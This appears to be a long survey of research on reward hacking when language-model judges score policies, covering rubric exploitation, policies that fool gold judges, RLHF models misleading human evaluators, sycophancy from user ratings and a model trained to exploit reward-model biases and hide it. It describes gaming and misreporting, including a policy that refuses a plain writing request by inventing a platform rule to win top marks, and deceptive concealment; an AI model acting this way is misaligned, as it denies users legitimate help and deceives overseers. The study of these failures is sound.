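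HealthBench gives a partly independent check, since its rubrics were not used in training. On 1,000 of its medical conversations, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.2925 at step 200 and fell to 0.2773 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.3190 at step 350 and stayed near that level. The weak judge's reward was highest at or near the end of the run, so it gave no reason to stop early.

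The decline was much milder than the collapses on sums and maths problems. Even at step 450, the policy trained with the weak judge scored above its starting point of about 0.23. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the policy with the highest training reward received a panel reward less than 2% below the panel's best. On these rubric-based measures, most of the later training brought no improvement, and only a little of it was harmful.

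Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting with a single random seed, so they can't say how much the results vary by chance. They did repeat the medical run with the weak judge on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points in both. The larger policies scored higher with the panel, but the share of undeserved new credit grew just as much. These runs are rough repeats of one of the four settings, and there are none for the strong judge.

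### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the same GPT-OSS-120B in a different role, as the "gold-standard" judge whose scores from 0 to 9 define what counts as a good answer. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, then used these models as judges to train three policies on general user requests. The gold judge graded the policies on 1,000 held-out requests but was not used directly in their training.

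Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others, called reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. Liu and colleagues trained their main reasoning judges in two stages. The small model first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, a step called distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for scores close to the gold judge's.

Every policy trained with a judge that scored responses without reasoning first ended up severely reward hacking. The training judge's scores rose, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's scores fell. With larger training judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. When policies were trained with distilled reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores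 kept rising.

Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers would not have predicted this. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha (agreement corrected for chance) multiplied by 100.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Result according to the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
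| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 89.3 | High scores |

The judge with the best agreement led to reward hacking, while a judge with nearly the worst agreement led to high scores. The judge's size and the length of its reasoning still mattered. A distilled reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters led to a milder form of hacking. An 8B judge that had learned to reason in about 43 tokens gave worse results than one that used about 200, and one that used about 980 gave the best results.

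This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that a grader that wrote out its reasoning led to collapse, while one that gave a direct verdict did not. But their graders compared maths answers with a known result, and neither study isolated the effect of reasoning on both kinds of task. Knowing only that a judge reasons is a poor way to predict whether it will stay reliable as a reward signal.

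### What the high scores were for

Liu and colleagues read the answers behind the high scores and found that the policy had learned to fool the gold judge as well. Their main example is a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. A user asks for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refuses and claims that the platform forbids such writing. It then adds a line that marks the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented platform rule that bans exactly what the user asked for. The gold judge accepted this rule and gave the answer 9 out of 9. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them used this strategy.

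The researchers had seen similar tricks in early tests, so the judge's instructions already contained rules against them. They rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect it. The gold judge's scores had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped, probably when the policy learned the trick. Some of the earlier, slower rise may have been real improvement.

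The trick also worked on a judge that was not part of the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In creative writing, the small Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's difficult technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. It added extra requirements to its answers, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as part of the user's request and mark the other answer down for missing them. The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark, so the starting model affected the results here too.

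In this design a judge is "gold" only because the researchers chose it as the standard. It is still a stand-in for the intended reward, and a policy that fools it gets a high score. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for training a good judge, but a small judge that copies this reasoning probably copies its blind spots too. These shared blind spots could explain the reasoning judges' success, because a policy that exploits them will score well with both judges, whereas exploiting a quirk of the small judge alone will lose points with the gold judge. A small gap between the two judges' scores can therefore mean that the policy has improved or that it has found an error they share.

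The same doubt applies to the strong judge's results in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. Their panel is a much harder test than a single gold judge, because a policy would have to fool models from three companies to earn the panel's credit. However, they compared the panel with human experts on answers from GPT-4 models, not on answers that training had optimised for a judge's score. Their HealthBench grader was GPT-4.1, the model that Liu's policies fooled. When the same three panel models judged without the rubric, they mostly preferred the untrained model's answers, so the policy trained with the strong judge had not fooled them completely.

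### When people are the judges

The obvious way to check a suspect judge is to have people read the answers themselves. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people can judge a model's answers after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually means training on a reward model that imitates people's ratings. They chose tasks with known correct answers so they could count the human evaluators' mistakes, but kept those correct answers out of the reward.

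In one task, a Llama-2-7B policy answered a question about a long story by picking one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five people hired through a freelancing site could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. The students could run the programs on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

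For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because their evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves.

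| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False positives before training | False positives after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Its accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first setting, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing between two options. These evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the evaluators had not become careless.

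After training, the model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments no longer switched sides. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

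### The dispute over the training code

A 2026 ICLR Blogposts critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attributes much of this result to faults in the code. In the reading task, the training code cut each story to a few hundred tokens. Using GPT-4o to check, the critics found that the remaining text was not enough to answer the question in 86 to 88% of the examples. The reward models received no part of the story, only the question, the two options and the model's argument.

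A judge that can't see the story will credit correct answers hardly more often than wrong ones, so J is close to zero. The policy can't find the right answer either, so it can learn almost nothing except b(y), the extra credit for a convincing argument. The critics argue that RLHF developers would treat both faults as major bugs, so the experiment can't show what ordinary RLHF does.

They reran the reading task with the general reward model. With the original code, the training reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They then switched to Llama 3.1, gave both models the full story and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

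The critics say that the missing text caused all of the hacking in this setting. But when they removed the text again while keeping the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell, so something else must have contributed to the original decline. They count this run as free of reward hacking. Under the broader definition used here, a run would still count as reward hacking if its training reward rose while accuracy stalled.

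Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators often don't have the full text and neither did the people whose judgments trained their first reward model. The critics reply that those people had other aids and that the original paper never mentions the restriction.

The critics have the better case on the training set-up. A paper that claims to study standard practice should say that its judge can't see the evidence. But the critics didn't repeat the human study or the setting in which false positives rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, even though the reward model there couldn't see the evidence either. The human results still show that a policy trained with a poorly informed judge can mislead people who have the text, but not how often this happens when the judge can check the facts.

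The programming result suffers less from these faults. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, a limit that may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But a program that passes two easy tests and fails the rest is a false positive of a kind that real programming tests also produce. The result rests on only ten evaluators, and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

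### User approval as a reward

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

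Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the new reward. The case fits the pattern of a systematic false positive, but it's unknown how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop it. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had been used as a reward. A model that has learned to win approval by agreeing with people will also do well in a test that counts approval. Distilled judges pose the same problem,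 because the measure used to check the policy shares the errors of the reward that trained it.

### Whether exploitation spreads

The policies described so far exploited errors that their judges actually rewarded. Researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model would also exploit errors that had not been rewarded. They trained a model to exploit supposed biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams of auditors to find out what it was doing. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B and published the model (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

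Sheshadri and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 fictional biases of reward models. In one, reward models rate recipes higher if they include chocolate, however unsuitable, and in another they prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word. (Both examples appear in *Diff Mining* (2026), which describes a method for detecting what a model has learned in later training.) The researchers then generated pairs of answers and trained the model to prefer the answer in each pair that exploited more of the biases. They left five biases out of this stage.

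The model exploited those five biases more often after the second stage, although the training had never rewarded it for doing so. It generalised less well when the researchers instead trained it only to imitate the high-scoring answers. After further training to hide its aim, the model almost never revealed it, even under persistent automated questioning.

The documents had described the left-out biases, so the model already knew about them. It had learned to act on a list of things that reward models supposedly like, including the items it had never practised. This doesn't show that a policy which exploits one real fault will look for others by itself, but it does suggest a risk for real training. Plenty of published research describes the biases of actual judges, and a model that has read it might not have to discover each one by trial and error. The experiment doesn't show whether exploiting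 a judge also makes a model less honest or less safe in unrelated ways.

A learned habit can also spread to prompts where the judge never rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The optional "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in ChatGPT's other answers.

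OpenAI compared training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as the words became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers produced without the instructions.

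OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers made this worse. Some of those answers became examples for later training, and a search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A judge's error can therefore affect later models even if nobody rewards the habit any more, because they learn it from the text.

This evidence is circumstantial, since OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the reward to see whether it would still mention goblins. But GPT-5.5 fits the explanation. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training examples, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. For its coding tool Codex, the company had to add an instruction not to mention the creatures.

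## Why penalising omissions becomes a reward for mentioning things

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins probably came from a reward that overrated a few words. A rubric can teach a bad habit even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. Developers want complete answers, so they often use an omission penalty, which is any reward rule under which an answer loses credit for leaving something out. A five-step argument suggests that such a penalty teaches a policy to list details instead of conveying the main point:

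1. Judges rarely notice what is missing unless someone tells them what to look for.
2. Developers therefore turn an omission penalty into a list of items that an answer must contain.
3. An answer can satisfy an item with a mention, wherever the mention stands and however little it helps the reader.
4. Padding the answer, burying the conclusion and adding false claims cost little.
5. Training therefore favours listing.

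Experiments support the first premise well. The next three depend on the developer's choices, so the conclusion holds for only some reward designs.

### What judges overlook

The most detailed evidence comes from AI scribes, programs that turn a medical consultation into a written note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in such notes. The usual automatic check is a language model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a judge can detect omissions.

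The test needed notes with a known gap. Public collections of consultations include clinicians' notes, but all 98 that Fox and colleagues audited differed from their transcripts in some important way. The researchers therefore had a model extract the facts from each transcript, checked the lists with other models, and repaired each note to match its list. They then planted a single error in a copy of the repaired note, which gave 500 pairs of clean and flawed notes. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacks a fact, and in the other 202 it contains something added or altered.

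The eight judge designs tested differed in three ways. The judge either checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether anything important was missing. It either answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It did this either once, or eight times with the results combined. All eight designs used the same GPT model, which answered without reasoning first.

Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below the clean version, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The table shows four of these designs, followed by two judges that list the facts first.

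| Judge | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Checks support, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Checks support, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Checks support and completeness, yes or no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Checks support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 |
| Lists the facts and checks them within one call, with room to reason | 0.978 | 0.670 |
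| Lists the facts, then gives a separate verdict on each | 0.661 | 0.795 |

Telling the judge to look for missing information raised its score on omissions by only 0.04 to 0.08. It also made the yes-or-no judges more likely to flag any note. They flagged 40 to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean notes. Better wording and an automatic search for better prompts didn't produce a usable detector at these settings. A Gemini model showed the same gap between the two kinds of error, although one of its two designs caught about a fifth of the flawed notes with few false alarms.

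GRPO compares the scores of answers to the same prompt, so paired discrimination is a better guide to training than flags on single notes. By that measure, the best of the eight designs still pushes a policy towards complete answers, though weakly. Fox and colleagues also removed only one fact from notes with roughly 25 to 33 important ones. Two answers to an open question can differ much more, and a judge may well detect a larger gap.

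Other tests support this. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared judges' scores with clinicians' views on whether a medical chatbot's answer was complete. On one dataset, the judges ranked a complete answer above an incomplete one 49 to 56% of the time, about chance. On HealthBench, the figure was 50 to 66%, excluding judges that worked the same way as the reference labels. Some of the mismatch could come from disagreement about what a complete answer needs.

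*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) avoids that difficulty by using 240 constructed tasks with a known set of correct answers. Models reviewed answer keys in which the researchers had either added two wrong entries or deleted two correct ones. In the weakest review set-up, which used a single model with no extra information, the reviewers caught 71 to 86% of the wrong entries but only 10 to 15% of the deletions. The largest model did somewhat better on deletions, but only by proposing many additions that didn't belong in the key.

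### Why omissions are hard to see

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked which ones were missing. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. A short program could solve the task perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, scored 71.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and invented lines. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead of removing any, three of the models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes.

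Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on other parts of their input when they produce each word. A model can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no position in the text to attend to. To test this idea, Fu and colleagues put a "missing line" marker at each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1.

This is weaker evidence for the attention hypothesis than it looks, because a marker also shows where the gaps are, which would help any reader, human or machine. Fu and colleagues propose the attention explanation only as an initial hypothesis. The models they tested date from 2025, and the top entries on the benchmark's web page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, are the same models. The clinical-notes study used newer models, so it is better evidence that the weakness has lasted.

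Fox and colleagues give a simpler version of the same idea. A judge can quote a false statement and check it, but when asked whether anything is missing, it has no text to quote. They cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught roughly a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors. The comparison is loose because the task was different, but it suggests that the asymmetry between errors and omissions may be specific to machine judges.

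### How the penalty turns into a list

A developer can give the judge something to check if an open question doesn't. In the most thorough version that Fox and colleagues tried, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another call marks each fact as present or absent. The list alone accounts for less than half of the improvement. On a held-out set of 151 pairs, a plain judge scored 0.570 on omissions. It reached 0.634 when its prompt included a ready-made list of facts but still asked for a single overall score. Separate verdicts on each fact in a similar list gave 0.786.

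This method resembles how the researchers built their test, which may have inflated its score. However, a cruder method that also listed the facts and checked each one, but used different prompts, scored 0.801 on the same pairs. No independent clinician has confirmed that the planted omissions are real failures of documentation. On single notes, the listing judge caught only 24.6% of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and the one-call version caught 36.9%, with a rate of 6.2%. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the false-alarm rates rose to 22.4% and 44.2% respectively, because real notes leave out many things.

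According to the second premise, developers respond to this weakness by writing lists, though the weakness may not fully explain why they do so. They also choose rubrics because many questions have no answer key, and because separate verdicts are easier to inspect than one overall mark. Most rubrics consist largely of presence criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, rather than absence criteria, which it meets by avoiding something.

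| Type | What the judge looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A topic | Discusses treatment options |
| Presence | A number of items | Names at least three symptoms |
| Presence | A specific statement | Says that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy |
| Presence | A safety notice | Advises the user to see a doctor |
| Absence | No false statements | Contains no medical errors or contradictions |
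| Absence | No forbidden content | Doesn't invent eligibility rules |

These examples come from Mahmoud and colleagues, who found that presence criteria carry most of the weight in the rubrics they studied. They think this is because the things an answer should include are easy to list, while an answer can mislead, ramble or overstate in too many ways to list. The experiment with the answer keys suggests another reason. A language model reviewing a draft rubric will probably spot a bad criterion more often than a missing one, so a rubric without any criterion against padding could easily pass.

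For a single criterion, penalising an omission and rewarding a mention amount to the same thing. Let g be 1 if the judge finds the item and 0 if not, and let w be the item's weight. A penalty for leaving it out is −w(1 − g), and

−w(1 − g) = w·g − w

A penalty of w for omitting something is equivalent to a reward of w for mentioning it, minus a constant. The constant is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Penalising the omission therefore trains the same policy as rewarding the mention.

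### What a mention earns

A presence criterion usually doesn't specify where an item should appear. Fox and colleagues found that position matters little to a judge that works through a list. In 57 pairs, they deleted the main statement of a fact but left a second mention elsewhere in the note. The listing judge, set to flag any note that lacked a critical fact, flagged none of the 57. This is arguably right, since the notes still contained the fact. But over nine in ten of the surviving mentions appeared under a different heading, where a busy reader might not look.

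A poor mention can also earn credit. Among the wrongly credited criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, the judge had checked only for the general topic in 21.1% of cases. In another 16.6%, the answer contained the main claim but lacked the reason or qualification that the criterion required.

Even a criterion that describes a fault can reward an answer for mentioning something. The only fault listed in the bicarbonate rubric is recommending the full dose without mentioning overcorrection. If the dangerous answer still recommends the full dose but adds that overcorrection can cause harm, it no longer has that fault, and its reward under the original weights rises from 10/23 to 11/23. The short safe answer stays at 10/23.

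False additions carry little penalty for a similar reason. A sum over presence criteria goes down only if an addition spoils an item the answer would otherwise have met. In the clinical notes, the judge with separate verdicts scored 0.661 on added or altered content, while the best of the ordinary judges scored 0.944. Some of these errors altered a listed fact, which can lower the score, so the judge probably misses purely invented content even more often. The list does not account for the whole gap, because a single prompt written specifically to find omissions scored 0.754, perhaps because it drew the judge's attention away from false content.

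A policy that has to guess what the rubric asks for therefore gains by adding any sentence that might match an item. Some constraints outside the rubric discourage this. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, limited answers to 2,000 tokens, which capped padding and meant that a policy that left its conclusion until last risked having it cut off.

### A worked example

Suppose a rubric gives the conclusion a weight of 5 and nine supporting details a weight of 1 each, for a total of 14. The policy writes three answers, and the judge scores them all correctly. The last column treats the three answers as a GRPO group.

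| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Clear: the conclusion and two details | 7/14 = 0.50 | −1.02 |
| Full list: all nine details, with the conclusion buried among them | 14/14 = 1.00 | +1.36 |
| List without the conclusion: all nine details | 9/14 = 0.64 | −0.34 |

Training discourages the clear answer most, more than the list that never reaches a conclusion. The example assumes that the seven extra details don't help the reader. They might help in a clinical note, where a missing allergy can be dangerous and the designer may want a full list.

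Now add a criterion against burying the conclusion or padding the answer, with weight w. The judge catches the fault in a list with probability q and never wrongly charges the clear answer. Under the usual formula, the average rewards are

clear answer: (7 + w) / (14 + w)

full list: (14 + (1 − q)·w) / (14 + w)

The clear answer scores higher only if q·w is greater than 7. If the judge always catches the fault, the new criterion must weigh more than 7, and therefore more than the conclusion. If the judge catches it half the time, the criterion must weigh more than 14, the total weight of the rest of the rubric. For the clear answer to beat the list that lacks the conclusion, q·w only has to exceed 2.

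The weight must be even larger if the judge sometimes penalises the clear answer by mistake. If this happens with probability f, the condition becomes (q − f)·w > 7, so with q = 0.5 and f = 0.2, the weight must exceed about 23. The criterion also deducts points only once per answer, however bad the padding is, so a policy that has already lost those points can keep adding details without losing more.

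### Three ways out

Giving the conclusion more weight to reflect its importance doesn't help the clear answer against the full list, because both contain it. The clear answer still loses by the seven details it omits. With a weight of 50 for the conclusion, the three answers score 52, 59 and 9 out of 59. This is an improvement, because training now discourages leaving out the conclusion. But once every answer states it, only the details separate the answers, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores the push towards listing to full strength.

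Lowering the weight of the details works better, because q·w only has to exceed the total weight of what the clear answer leaves out. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, an essential conclusion would count 1.0, each optional detail 0.3 and a fault 0.9. The seven missing details would total 2.1, so a single fault criterion would still be too light even if the judge always caught the fault. Three separate fault criteria would be enough if the judge caught each fault more than 78% of the time.

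A criterion can also require the conclusion to be prominent, for example by awarding its 5 points only if it appears in the first two sentences. The full list with the buried conclusion then drops to 9/14, which is still more than the clear answer's 7/14. The highest-scoring answer now opens with the conclusion and then lists all nine details, so the main point is easy to find but the padding remains. Such a criterion is probably easier to apply than a rule against burying the conclusion, since the judge only has to check the first two sentences.

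Finally, a holistic judge needs no checklist and can directly penalise an answer that lists everything. For their evaluation without rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges to mark down padding and information "buried in noise", and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several errors. In the clinical-notes results, however, judges given an open question caught added falsehoods far more reliably than omissions, so a policy trained on their scores might learn that it can leave things out without penalty. Holistic scoring doesn't guarantee short answers either, since some reward models give longer answers higher scores even without a rubric.

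The one-call judge in Fox and colleagues' study combines the two approaches. It lists the facts, checks the note against them and then gives a single score. It detected omissions slightly better than the best of the eight ordinary designs and still scored 0.978 on added or altered content. Implicit aggregation is similar in that the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark. The grader may still give higher marks to answers that cover more items, but no formula requires it to award points for every mention.

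## What training runs show about listing and the main point

If a reward gives credit for mentioning items, a policy trained on it should write longer answers that cover more of them, and a reader without the rubric may well like those answers less. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this with the medical policy they trained using the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

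The three panel models compared the trained policy's answers to 500 medical prompts with the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without it. Without the rubric, each panel model rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then gave an overall score. It judged every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the answer that came first.

The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without it. The same three models judged both times, so a difference in skill between judges can't explain the reversal.

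| Quality, rated without the rubric | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The instructions for the version without the rubric probably account for part of this, since they favoured short accurate answers over long lists with errors. The scale for factual correctness also counts false claims rather than measuring their share. An answer gets 7 for none, 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. Tripling an answer's length can therefore lower its mark even if the share of false claims stays the same.

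The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the same judges penalized the trained model much less on HealthBench. Among prompts where both kinds of judging produced a winner, the panel without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 82% of the ordinary medical prompts but only 57% of the HealthBench conversations. The overall rating on HealthBench fell by just 0.24.

Answer length better explains the milder ratings on HealthBench than its rubrics do. The policy's answers became 2.8 times as long on the ordinary medical prompts but only 1.7 times as long on HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight and absence criteria 22.5%. But those rubrics can't explain the milder ratings, because the policy never trained on them and the judges didn't see them in this comparison.

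### Which criteria the policy learned to meet

To see where the rubric score came from, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Presence criteria made up 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

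| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety notice | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A number of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style, such as plain language | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| No forbidden content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

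The 90.2% figure is slightly too high because it includes the style criteria. Meeting a criterion such as "Uses clear, jargon-free language" helps the reader, and a response can't do that just by listing facts. Without the style criteria, presence criteria still hold 78.9% of the weight.

The biggest gains came where a mention requires the least knowledge. A policy can recommend seeing a doctor in almost any medical answer without knowing anything about the question. Naming a topic takes slightly more knowledge, and making the exact statement that a rubric requires takes the most. Safety notices carry 8.4% of the weight but produced about a fifth of the total rise in the rubric score.

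However, specific statements produced nearly half of the rise, because they carry so much weight. The policy did learn to supply more of the content specified in the rubrics, and the judges without a rubric also rated its answers more complete. But it added this content inefficiently. The untrained model's answers averaged 2,086 characters and met about 13 percentage points of presence criteria per thousand characters, while the 3,692 characters that training added brought about 4 points per thousand.

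### Length, false claims and the judge's share of the damage

Longer answers contain more claims, and some of them are false. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training. Pooling all the prompts would have hidden the pattern, because hard prompts have both lower rubric scores and more errors. When an answer met more presence criteria, it also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), to make more claims (0.44) and to make more false ones (0.20). The correlation with the share of claims that were false was almost exactly zero. So the extra text seems to have been about as reliable as the rest, but it added false claims along with true ones. The added true claims don't help a patient who acts on a false one.

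These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that meeting absence criteria had no relationship with length, but the share of those criteria that the answers met barely changed, so it could hardly have tracked a steep rise in length.

The other three training runs show how much of the decline came from the judge.

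| Run | Growth in answer length | Change in overall rating without the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Science, weak judge | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Medicine, strong judge | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, strong judge | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

With the same rubrics, the stronger judge cut the decline by more than half in both subjects, so much of the harm under the weak judge came from undeserved credit. The decline that remained under the strong judge is an upper limit on the harm done by the rubrics, since that judge also credited some criteria that the panel rejected. Length alone doesn't explain the ratings, because the science policy trained with the weak judge became less wordy than the medical policy trained with the strong one, yet its ratings fell more.

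At 4.1 times the original length, the medical answers under the weak judge would average about 8,500 characters. That is close to the 2,000-token limit used in training, so the limit may have stopped them from growing further.

### What the experiment leaves open

No run changed the rubric, so the runs do not establish that presence criteria caused the lengthening. Establishing that would require training the same policy with the same judge on reweighted criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues name as a next step. The four runs compared here also each used one random seed and the same 7-billion-parameter policy, and the ratings without a rubric came from language models instead of patients or doctors.

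More importantly for the claim about listing, nobody measured whether the answers conveyed their main point. Neither completeness, which is about coverage, nor conciseness, which is about padding, measures this. An answer that opens with a clear conclusion and then runs on for a page would score badly on conciseness but still tell the reader what matters. The main point is often a specific statement, and the policy learned to make more of the specific statements that the rubrics wanted. It's possible that more of its answers contained the main point after training, but that readers would have had more trouble finding it.

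### Captions that leave things out

Replacing the checklist with one overall score can produce the opposite fault, where the policy says too little. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes this problem in long image captions, where a policy can avoid false claims by leaving out detail.

The researchers trained a version of Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that reads images, on 10,000 pictures with eight captions each. In one set of runs, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10, with or without a reference caption for comparison. The training reward rose quickly and false claims became rarer, but the captions became much shorter and left out more of what the pictures showed, especially when the judge had no reference. On a public captioning test, the average score of the model trained without a reference fell from 69.5 to 65.8, and its score on counting objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1.

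This was an unintended result of asking the judge to score overall quality rather than false claims alone. It probably happened because the judge overlooked omissions, much as judges do with clinical notes. In another policy's captions, Gemini found 0.80 missing facts per caption when it had a human reference and 0.44 when it did not. Two judges also agreed less about missing facts than about false claims.

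A reward that checked only the claims an answer makes would encourage omission more directly, because one safe statement would earn full marks. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) used such a measure to rank existing models on their explanations of strategy decisions in Formula 1 races, where the timing data yields a full list of the checkable facts behind each decision. On the Portuguese questions, Grok 4.3 had the highest share of supported claims, at 89%, but it stated only 46% of the relevant facts and ranked last of six models when the score counted both. The margins were narrow, and no policy was trained on this measure, but the measure ignores omissions, and training could exploit that.

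### Changing the price of an omission

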